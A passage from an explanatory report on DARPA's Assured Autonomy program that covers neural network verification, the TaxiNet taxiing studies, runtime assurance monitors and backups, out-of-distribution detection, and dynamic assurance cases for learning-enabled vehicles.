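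The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists 25 tools in 26 entries, because one tool appears twice. Eight entries are under formal verification, but only one is under "Assurance Arguments and Assurance Cases" and only one is under "Confidence Estimation and Monitoring." A count of tools is a crude measure of effort, and some tools do more than one job. ReSonAte, for example, estimates the changing level of risk while a system runs, but is listed under "Recovery and Resilience." Still, the catalog has many more methods for checking a machine beforehand than for keeping its assurance case up to date.

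Nine entries are listed under "Other Technologies." Some clearly belong, such as Revel, which keeps a learning system within safe limits during training. Others are less closely related to safety, such as a fast version of AlphaZero, a game-playing algorithm from the AI company DeepMind, and a method for training neural networks more efficiently. A learned component needs a training method, so there may have been a good reason to fund this work. But its inclusion shows how wide a range of research the name could cover, even within a single program.

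DARPA wanted the tools to form part of complete design systems. Only four entries in the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal are labeled "Integrated Tools," including VerifAI and the ALC design studio. The portal's operators have partly met DARPA's goal by offering "design studios" in which an engineer can train an algorithm, generate test cases, verify the result and produce an argument for its safety. This is close to the workflow Neema described in 2017, but it is not evidence that an engineer outside the program has taken a product through all of these steps.

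The portal was still online in September 2026, more than four years after the program's planned end. It is part of a family of online communities whose infrastructure the National Science Foundation supports, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. One of these, the Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization, promotes the portal on its *CPS Tools and Design Studios Homepage*. So a second federal agency is helping to keep the name in use, although paying for shared web infrastructure is a much smaller commitment than funding new research. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announced a similar portal for another DARPA program, on certifying software.

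There are a few signs of outside interest in the tools. Robotistry, a wiki about verifying autonomous systems, refers to an "Assured Autonomy compendium" and highlights VerifAI, Scenic and OVERT. Scenic is a language for describing the surroundings in which engineers want to test a robot or a car. A mention on a wiki doesn't show that industry uses the tools regularly. The portal shows that the tools remained available after the contracts ended, but it gives no usage figures, and a website can stay online for years after people stop maintaining the software on it.

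### How the program ended

DARPA started the program with a briefing, a press release and a call for proposals, but its end is harder to date. In August 2021 Barve described the program as active. By May 9, 2022, just after the planned finish, the Pentagon's operational test office was listing William Martin as the project's lead instead of Neema. The office described the goal in the present tense and mentioned neither results nor a closing date. This is consistent with a program that ran for its full 48 months, but the listing could also have been out of date, or DARPA could have extended some of the contracts.

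On June 1, 2022, DARPA called for proposals for another program on learning systems, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, reusing the word "Assured" from the earlier program's name.

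## How can a learned component be checked before it is used?

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network will never produce a certain kind of bad output for any input in a stated range, including inputs they never tested. Researchers call this neural network verification. In Neema's plan, the monitors and the assurance case would depend on these proofs. Verification works well for small networks with a few numerical inputs. Networks that interpret camera images are much harder to verify, partly because of their size but mainly because nobody can say exactly which images a proof should cover.

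### From a property to a proof

The work usually has four steps:

1. The engineer states a property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, the inputs might be all situations with another aircraft close on the left. The condition might be that the network never advises a left turn.
2. A program called a verifier computes bounds on the outputs, meaning limits that they cannot exceed for any input in the set.
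3. If the bounds satisfy the condition, the property holds for every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many.
4. If they do not, the verifier looks for a counterexample, which is a particular input that breaks the condition, or it computes tighter bounds and tries again.

A verifier can also run out of time before it finds either a proof that the network is safe or a counterexample.

### A network small enough to check by hand

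Most verifiers work on networks built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each point in the network. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, so the method cannot prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

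But the property is true, because the network computes the absolute value of x, which is never more than 1 in this range. The bound of 2 is correct but loose, because the method treats the neurons separately and lets both reach 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. When x is between 0 and 1, −x is zero or negative, so the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the engineer has proved the property.

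Another remedy is to use a better bound. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, a straight line that touches the function at both ends of the range. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel because the lines preserve the connection between the neurons, which the simple ranges lost. This proves the property without splitting into cases. The best verifiers now combine the two remedies, carrying straight-line bounds through the network and splitting into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

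### Why large networks cost more

In the example, a single split settled both neurons. In general, a verifier may have to consider each undecided neuron both switched on and switched off, so n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds eliminate most cases, many at a time, but no known method is fast for every network. The problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026), so computer scientists believe it is hard in the worst case.

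ACAS Xu, a standard test for verification methods, is a set of 45 neural networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes only five numbers as input. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took seconds, others took days, and some attempts never finished. By 2025, an annual competition allowed 116 seconds for each attempt.

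### How good the verifiers are

Researchers have held this competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won in 2025. It produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. Its score of 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 means that it was nearly always the best tool, not that it solved nearly every problem.

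The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again. A new tool called vibecheck came second, ahead of tools that research groups had been developing for years. Two people at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

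The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to how useful a proof is. Many of the image problems concern tiny changes to one picture. For instance, a benchmark on indoor robots requires proving that a network still recognizes an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter. Such a proof may be hard to obtain and still give little evidence of how the robot will perform in another room.

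Verifiers also make mistakes. Under the stricter of two scoring methods in 2025, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst of them relies on sampling and does not claim to give true proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The organizers tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026 and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. An assurance case that cites a verifier's result also depends on the verifier being correct.

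### Did DARPA pay for these tools?

Several well-known verifiers come from universities that took part in Assured Autonomy. Vanderbilt develops NNV, which came fifth in 2026. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania created Verisig, and Stanford researchers helped create Marabou. But a university in the program could have paid for a tool with other money, so this overlap does not establish that the program funded any of the three.

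The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal credits DARPA's program with supporting new verification methods by the Collins Aerospace team, which included Stanford. The 2025 competition report, whose writers include a Vanderbilt researcher, acknowledges support from the Air Force, the National Science Foundation and DARPA's later ANSR program, but not Assured Autonomy. The company MathWorks and the research institute CEA-List covered the computing costs. So by 2025 at the latest, neural network verification had sponsors outside the Assured Autonomy program.

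### From one network to a moving vehicle

A network that steers a car affects its own future inputs, because each turn of the wheel changes the position the sensors measure next. Engineers call this a closed loop. A proof about a single output does not show that the car will stay on the road.

Reachability analysis extends the proof over time. The engineer starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. A verifier bounds the commands the network could give for any state in that set. The engineer then uses the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle could be in a moment later, and repeats the process from there. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the vehicle cannot collide within the period analyzed, provided the equations are right.

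Sasaki and colleagues report on another annual competition, this one for closed-loop systems. One of its problems is an adaptive cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a new command every tenth of a second. Teams must prove that when the car in front brakes suddenly, the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. All four teams in 2026 succeeded, with proofs that took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, although one team assumed that the network adjusts its commands continuously.

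Loose bounds cause more trouble here because each step starts with the excess from the previous one. In another problem, a spacecraft approaches a second one and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated approaches looked stable, but when the team behind a tool called CORA computed the set of reachable states, the set grew too large to be useful. The team behind JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds, and the full problem was still unsolved in 2026.

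None of the controllers in this competition has more than about a thousand neurons, and the largest vehicle models have 12 dimensions. Neema had hoped for 100 by 2022. The organizers choose the problems, so these figures are not a strict upper limit, but the teams still fail on some of the problems.

### The taxiing aircraft

The cruise control network receives a handful of measurements. Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which several of DARPA's teams used as a test problem, has a camera instead. A network called TaxiNet looks at a picture from the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far it is pointing away from it. A simple formula then sets the steering angle:

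φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the distance from the centerline in meters and θ is the heading error in degrees.

Katz, Corso and colleagues at Stanford (2021) analyzed a small version of this system in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The work studied the DARPA program's test problem but was not a product of the program, since NASA and the National Science Foundation supported it. The team wanted to prove that the aircraft would never leave the runway, whose edges were 10 meters from the centerline, and would move toward the middle.

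The camera images were an obstacle because they gave the network so many inputs to check. The original color images measured 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). Even after the researchers reduced them to 8 by 16 grayscale pixels, the network had 128 inputs. Splitting each input into just two ranges would give 2¹²⁸ cases, most of which would look nothing like a runway.

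So Katz and colleagues put a second network in front of the first. They trained this network, an image generator, on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of a 200-meter stretch of one runway. It takes four numbers and produces a runway picture. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two account for differences between pictures taken from the same position, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Together, the two networks estimate the aircraft's position from four inputs instead of 128.

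The proof then went as follows:

1. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined networks could produce with any picture from the generator.
3. Equations for an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second showed which cells the aircraft could reach next.
4. The researchers marked every cell off the runway as unsafe. They then worked backward, marking any cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one.

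The unmarked cells were safe, and they included every position on the runway as long as the aircraft was pointing roughly along it. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edges and turned outward, some of which probably could not have turned in time whatever the network did. For the second property, the researchers started with all positions on the runway and headings within 10 degrees of straight. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable states shrank to a small region near the centerline, and it stayed there.

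This is a proof about a network that steers by camera, but it holds only for pictures that the generator can make. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this and measured the gap by finding the closest generated picture to each of the 10,000 originals. Most had a close match, but the originals were themselves simulated and did not cover other weather or times of day. The researchers also narrowed the generator's range after a first attempt at verification, because its most extreme settings produced pictures with visible flaws. That was reasonable, and they checked that it did little harm to the match with the originals. It also shows how much the person who defines the set of images can influence the result.

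*SAVER* (2024) analyzed TaxiNet outside that set by adding random noise to every pixel and starting the aircraft 5 meters from the centerline, pointing 10 degrees off course. After 100 meters, or 20 seconds, the aircraft could not reach a 90% likelihood of being within 1 meter of the centerline. This does not contradict the Stanford proof, because the generator did not produce noisy pictures of that kind. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, which is much stricter than staying on the runway.

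The Stanford networks are still in use. VNN-COMP has a benchmark made from the joined generator and controller, and 60 of the main track's problems in 2026 came from that benchmark.

### Can anyone specify "sees the runway correctly"?

Some tasks are easy to specify, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the examples of finding the largest of several numbers and sorting them. For perception, *Generate and Verify* (2020) argues that it is impossible to write a specification that verifiers can use. This is the most serious objection to verifying perception networks, because faster computers and tighter bounds would not resolve it.

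TaxiNet's correct output is simple to specify because it is a number, the aircraft's true position. The inputs are harder, since someone has to define which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a runway. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) points out that researchers often avoid this question by allowing every possible pixel value, and that this makes useful results hard to obtain.

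The most common way around the problem is to start from labeled photographs and prove that small changes to each one do not alter the answer. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this "data as specification" and objects that, however good a verifier's bounds are, its proof covers only a small neighborhood around each photograph. A new picture taken from a moving aircraft will usually fall outside all of these neighborhoods.

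Image generators and simulators allow checks to cover a wider range of inputs. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues proposed verifying a network against everything a simulator could produce, whereas ordinary simulation tests only the scenes somebody runs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a network as the specification. To check that a car brakes for stop signs, engineers would train a second network to recognize stop signs and prove that the car brakes whenever that network detects one. Regulators might issue approved reference networks. But the proof cannot establish that the simulator resembles the world or that the reference network recognizes stop signs, so somebody has to check that separately.

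The Collins team wrote contracts between components. A contract sets out what a component may assume and what it must deliver. TaxiNet's contract might be to estimate the aircraft's position to within a meter whenever the runway is visible. The steering software's contract might be to keep the aircraft on the runway as long as the estimates are that accurate. Engineers can use ordinary equations, without analyzing images, to prove that the steering software meets its contract. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a related idea to TaxiNet, generating the assumptions about perception that the whole system's safety depends on. Contracts don't prove that TaxiNet's estimates are accurate, but they specify exactly what engineers need evidence for. This is the form of conditional evidence that Neema had asked for.

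That evidence can be statistical. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error rates. To build the table, they sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled pictures, and counted how often it chose each band. When the aircraft was heading roughly straight, for example, TaxiNet classified its heading correctly 67.5% of the time. A program used the table to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 meters from the centerline or turn more than 35 degrees.

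TaxiNet put the position in the correct band for only 62% of the pictures, but the pattern of errors matters more than the total. Of the 7,024 pictures taken away from the center, the network placed eight on the wrong side of the centerline. The aircraft will usually still steer the right way if the network gets the side right but the distance wrong. A proof that required a correct answer for every picture would fail here, but engineers can use the table to work out how much the errors matter.

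Calculating the risk over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, because the size of the network does not affect the calculation once the table exists. Calculating how uncertain the risk estimate was, given the limited number of pictures, took far longer. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not do this for more than four steps within their two-hour limit.

The calculation assumes that the 11,108 pictures are a fair, independent sample of what the camera will see, and that conditions do not change. Neither assumption is safe on a real runway. Successive pictures share the same light and tire marks, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next, and fog can make the whole table wrong.

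## How is a learning system kept safe once it is running?

Engineers mostly keep a learning system safe by adding a monitor that watches the machine and a simpler, trusted backup that takes over before the machine crosses a safety limit, so that safety doesn't depend on the learned part alone. This approach, called runtime assurance, is older than DARPA's program. Continual assurance builds on it by connecting the monitors to the machine's assurance case.

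In May 2016, a runtime assurance system saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the system automatically rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue. The system only had to compare the aircraft's path with the ground and needed no information about the pilot's condition. Engineers hope to supervise neural networks in the same way.

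### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It combines a complex unverified controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a switch that selects between them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not been. The computer runs the fast program first, but only lets it rearrange the items, not add or delete any. A short verified check then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

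Vehicles are harder, because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's design, the switch accepts any command, correct or not, that would leave the vehicle in a state from which the backup could still recover. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

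The design works only if the unverified software cannot corrupt the backup, and the backup runs on time and keeps functioning despite the faults that engineers have planned for.

Sha had worked on related problems since at least 1995, when Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi published *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, an early report from Carnegie Mellon University. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity," the paper that gave the idea its slogan, appeared in 2001, according to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised.

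### A braking example

Imagine a vehicle moving toward an obstacle at a constant 10 meters per second. A learned controller drives it, and the backup does nothing except brake at 5 meters per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters

The switch checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle covers 2 meters between checks. If the switch braked only at 10 meters or less, it might measure 10.1 meters, do nothing, and not check again until 8.1 meters, which is too late. So it must brake whenever it measures 12 meters or less. A vehicle at 12.1 meters can safely continue, because it will still have 10.1 meters left at the next check.

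Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that satisfy the safety rule now and states from which the vehicle can keep satisfying it. At full speed and 5 meters from an obstacle, this vehicle has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. The switch has to keep the vehicle out of all such states, so engineers must know exactly what the backup can do.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 3 meters too far. The switch still acts at a reading of 12 meters, but the obstacle is only 9 meters away, and the vehicle hits it at about 3 meters per second. If the checks are badly timed, braking starts just over 7 meters away and the impact is at about 5.5 meters per second. The collision happens even though the learned controller and the brakes work correctly, because the switch applies a correct calculation to the wrong distance.

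An engineer could add a 3-meter margin and brake at 15 meters, but somebody would have to establish that the error never exceeds 3 meters. If the distance comes from a camera and a neural network, the engineer must again prove that the network perceives correctly. The guarantee also depends on the road. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 meters per second squared, the vehicle needs 12.5 meters to stop, and even a perfect sensor does not prevent the crash.

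The Collins Aerospace team, working on Boeing's taxiing aircraft for DARPA, avoided some of this difficulty by using other sensors. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes monitors that estimated the aircraft's distance from the centerline using satellite positioning, inertial measurements and conventional image processing. The software continually selected the monitor with the highest confidence and ordered the aircraft to proceed normally, slow down or halt. To provoke failures, the team used a badly trained network, for example one trained only on morning pictures and then run at four in the afternoon. The slides illustrate how a check can avoid depending on the component it is checking, but they show the monitor intervening in individual runs and give no success rates.

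### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check the network's inputs for distribution shift. A common method starts by scoring how unusual each input is. For example, engineers might train a second network to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds pictures well when they resemble the ones it was trained on and badly when they don't, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

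A score of 37 means nothing by itself, so engineers compare it with the scores of n familiar pictures that they kept out of training, called calibration cases. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (number of calibration cases at least as strange + 1)/(n + 1)

Suppose nine of 999 calibration pictures are at least as strange as the new one. Then p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less would raise one here.

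This formula limits false alarms however crude the strangeness score is. If a new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%. But Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this holds only on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. An engineer with an unlucky set could get too many false alarms for as long as the monitor is in use. The paper also presents a stricter version that gives each user a stated level of confidence that the limit holds for their own set, though it sometimes misses more of the truly strange cases. Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch a dangerous picture, because a poor score may rank fog as ordinary.

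For a camera taking 20 pictures a second, a 5 percent false alarm rate also means one false alarm every second. Monitors therefore look for a run of small p-values. One method calculates 0.5/√p for each picture and multiplies the results together. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so ten in a row multiply to nearly 10 million. A single p-value of 0.01 among ordinary pictures has little effect, because a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.7, and five of those bring the product back below 1.

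### A monitor tested in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested monitors of this kind on an emergency braking system. Both were at Vanderbilt University, and DARPA was one of their sponsors. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stopped car from about 100 meters away at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour. One neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and another, trained by trial and error, applied the brakes. The car was supposed to stop 1 to 3 meters short.

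The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the distance network on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20, and its average error on test images was 0.56 meters. They collected another 2,040 images under the same conditions for calibration. The rain affected only the camera images, not the car's braking, so any collision would be due to perception.

They then ran 200 simulated drives. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and rose past 20 during the approach in the other 92. In one of those 92, the distance error grew to almost 11 meters and the car hit the one in front.

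The researchers compared two ways of scoring strangeness, each with six settings:

| Result | Scoring by rebuilding the image | Scoring by distance from a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 108 familiar drives | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Missed detections in 92 unfamiliar drives | 0 | 0 |
| Average delay after the rain passed 20 | 0.9 to 1.0 seconds | 0.6 to 1.0 seconds |
| Typical computing time per image | 19 to 75 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

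These results are good, with some reservations. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave a short delay, and they do not mention using separate drives for that search, so the monitors might do worse on new drives. Their p-value also leaves out the "+ 1" in the formula above, which weakens the guarantee for the strangest images. The sample is also small, so even a monitor with no false alarms in 108 drives could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7% per drive, at 95% confidence.

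Images arrived every 50 milliseconds, so the slowest setting, at 75 milliseconds, could not have kept up. The delay also matters because a car at 90 kilometers per hour covers 25 meters in a second. The researchers stopped each simulation when an alarm sounded, so the experiment shows that the monitors detected the rain, but not that a backup would have had time to prevent the crash.

### From an alarm to a safety claim

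An image can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos used painted lines on the road to mislead a self-driving network. Their monitors raised the alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that we can tell little from an odd-looking image of a stop sign about how far a proof of collision safety still applies.

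Like Neema's scheme, their solution pairs a proof with monitors for its assumptions. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption, such as a limit on sensor noise, is true, and the computer combines the estimates. If safety requires two independent assumptions and the monitors give each a probability of 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In simulations of a car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined confidence matched the true frequencies better than the individual monitors and predicted safety violations.

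A dynamic assurance case extends this to the whole safety argument. In a traditional assurance case, engineers make the argument once, before the machine enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) notes that nobody is supposed to update it often. If it needs changing after the machine is in use, it was wrong to begin with. Neema had asked instead for a case that a computer could re-evaluate while the machine was running.

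Take the taxiing aircraft. The top claim might be that it stays on the runway, with three narrower claims underneath:

- The steering software keeps the aircraft on the runway if it receives position estimates accurate to within a meter. The evidence is a proof.
- The camera network's estimates are that accurate. The evidence is a set of tests on pictures taken in clear weather.
- The brakes can stop the aircraft within a known distance. The evidence is a series of brake tests.

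When fog sets off the camera monitor, the claim about the network loses its support, because the tests did not include fog. The proof about steering is still valid, but its condition may no longer hold, so the top claim loses support too. The claim about the brakes is unaffected, so the aircraft can still rely on them to stop.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a version of this for Boeing's aircraft, with money from the Assured Autonomy program. The system checked the claim that the aircraft stays within 2 meters of the centerline. A statistical model used the latest picture, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to calculate the probability that this was true, now and for the next two seconds. If the chance of being 2 meters or more off center reached 30%, the claim failed. The computer translated the result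 into a command to stop, slow down or continue. The team chose 30% with help from their industry partners, to balance the risk of running off the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

They tested the model in a flight simulator against the network's own estimates:

| Conditions | Departures detected by the network | Departures detected by the model | False alarms from the network | False alarms from the model |
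|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |

Here a departure means being more than 2 meters off center, and a false alarm means reporting a departure when the aircraft was within that limit. The last two rows come from a second network, trained only on pictures taken in clear weather. Under an overcast midday sky, that network detected almost none of its own errors. The added model detected nearly all of them but raised a false alarm in one case out of five. The researchers said they were cautiously optimistic and that their validation was not exhaustive.

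They also recommended changing the written argument only between missions, because it exists to convince people, although a computer can update a probability while the aircraft is moving. Denney and Pai continued this work after the program's planned end. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), they linked measurements of safety in operation to the parts of the assurance case that depend on them.

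Progress in joining the stages has been slow. Eight years after Neema's briefing, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) still presents a single process for design-time proof, monitoring and later updates as new, and describes most earlier work as handling those stages separately.

### Estimating the risk of a collision

ReSonAte, another Vanderbilt product of the Assured Autonomy program, estimates how likely an accident is from moment to moment. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. On the left are threats, such as a stopped car in the lane. In the middle is the loss of control they could lead to, such as approaching that car too fast. On the right is the collision. Barriers stand along the way, and the risk depends on how often they fail:

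collision rate = threat rate × P(driving network fails) × P(emergency brake fails)

Suppose that a stopped car appears once a minute, the driving network fails to slow down in 10% of cases, and the emergency brake fails in 20%. The collision rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 a minute, or about a 2% chance of a collision in the next minute. If something then blocks a camera and the network's failure rate rises to 50%, the chance of a collision increases to nearly 10%. When the estimate passes a preset threshold, the computer withdraws the corresponding claim in the assurance case and can order the car to stop.

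Hartsell and colleagues obtained the real failure rates from simulation. For one barrier, they ran 300 scenarios in which a stopped or slow vehicle was the only threat, and counted how often the network failed under different conditions. Detectors for blurred and blocked cameras and a monitor for unfamiliar images identified those conditions. The emergency brake used radar instead of the cameras, and its failure rate depended on the rain.

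They then tested ReSonAte in 46 new scenes with varying weather, brightness and camera faults, for a total of 608 results. The researchers compared ReSonAte's changing estimates with a constant estimate equal to the average rate in these tests, 0.829 collisions a minute. This gave the constant estimate an advantage, because nobody could have known the average in advance. ReSonAte's estimates still fit the results much better, with a difference in log-likelihood of 30.9, which means the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under them. Above one collision a minute, however, ReSonAte tended to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it but could make a car stop for no reason.

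The paper does not report how often this would have happened, because it compares estimated rates with collisions instead of counting alarms. The simulated car also crashed far more often than any real product would, which made the failure rates easy to measure. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in a finished system come from rare combinations of conditions, which random simulation seldom produces. The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently under given conditions. ReSonAte allows for rain because the designers included it, but an unmeasured common cause, such as mud over both the camera and the radar, would make the estimate too low.

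The risk calculation itself takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for each cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer. Time per cycle is not the same as computing load, but this increase is clearly far above the 10% overhead that Neema had hoped for.

Hartsell and colleagues also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. After 45 seconds, the efficiency of one of its six thrusters fell to 60%, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle's software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. The estimate responded to the repair as well as the fault, but this was a single run, and the researchers called the result preliminary because they were still checking such estimates against more simulations.

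### Objections and replies

The backup may be too cautious to be useful. Engineers often can't calculate the full set of states from which it could recover, so they use a smaller set that they can prove safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this set may be much smaller. The switch will then interrupt the learned controller when it is doing nothing dangerous. One response is the Collins team's "slow" command, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitors time to become more certain, so the aircraft halts less often. Another is a filter that slightly adjusts the learned controller's command instead of replacing it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object that such filters need heavy onboard computation and can make the controls jitter. They gave a mobile robot several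 backup controllers to choose from, which widened the range in which the learned controller could operate. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

Unmonitored assumptions are a more serious problem. A monitor for rain, for example, does not detect a loose camera mount. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose working through the safety argument to decide what needs monitoring. This should catch assumptions that somebody wrote down and then forgot, but it can't reveal one that never occurred to anyone. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) presents a method that predicts safety violations directly, without first checking whether the input is unfamiliar. The method adjusts as the machine runs and keeps a statistical guarantee under any amount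 of distribution shift. That is stronger than the guarantee of the p-value above, which applies only to familiar inputs. The guarantee is still probabilistic, so it does not rule out an error at a critical moment.

Some missions have no safe state to retreat to. An airplane, unlike a car, can't safely stop partway through a trip. Engineers often use a safe path instead of a safe position, such as a circle for an airplane or an orbit for a spacecraft. But an airplane can circle only until it runs out of fuel, and Neema's imaginary ship would lose the vessel it was trailing if it stopped. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly addresses this with a computer that checks, for each high-level command, whether the car could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This may keep a vehicle from getting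 into a position where every option is bad, but it doesn't create a safe option where none exists.

Cofer raised the most important objection for learned components, which is that engineers may not be able to build a monitor and backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because satellite positioning can locate an aircraft on a mapped runway without interpreting pictures. The F-16's rescue system had an equally simple check to make. Recognizing a pedestrian has no such shortcut. Radar can detect that something is ahead, which may be enough for emergency braking. But if the safe action depends on what the object is or what it will do next, the backup may need a learned component of its own, and the simplicity that made Sha's design work is lost. Runtime assurance is therefore much more convincing when a machine can check its safety limit with basic measurements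 than when the check requires understanding a scene.

### An aviation standard

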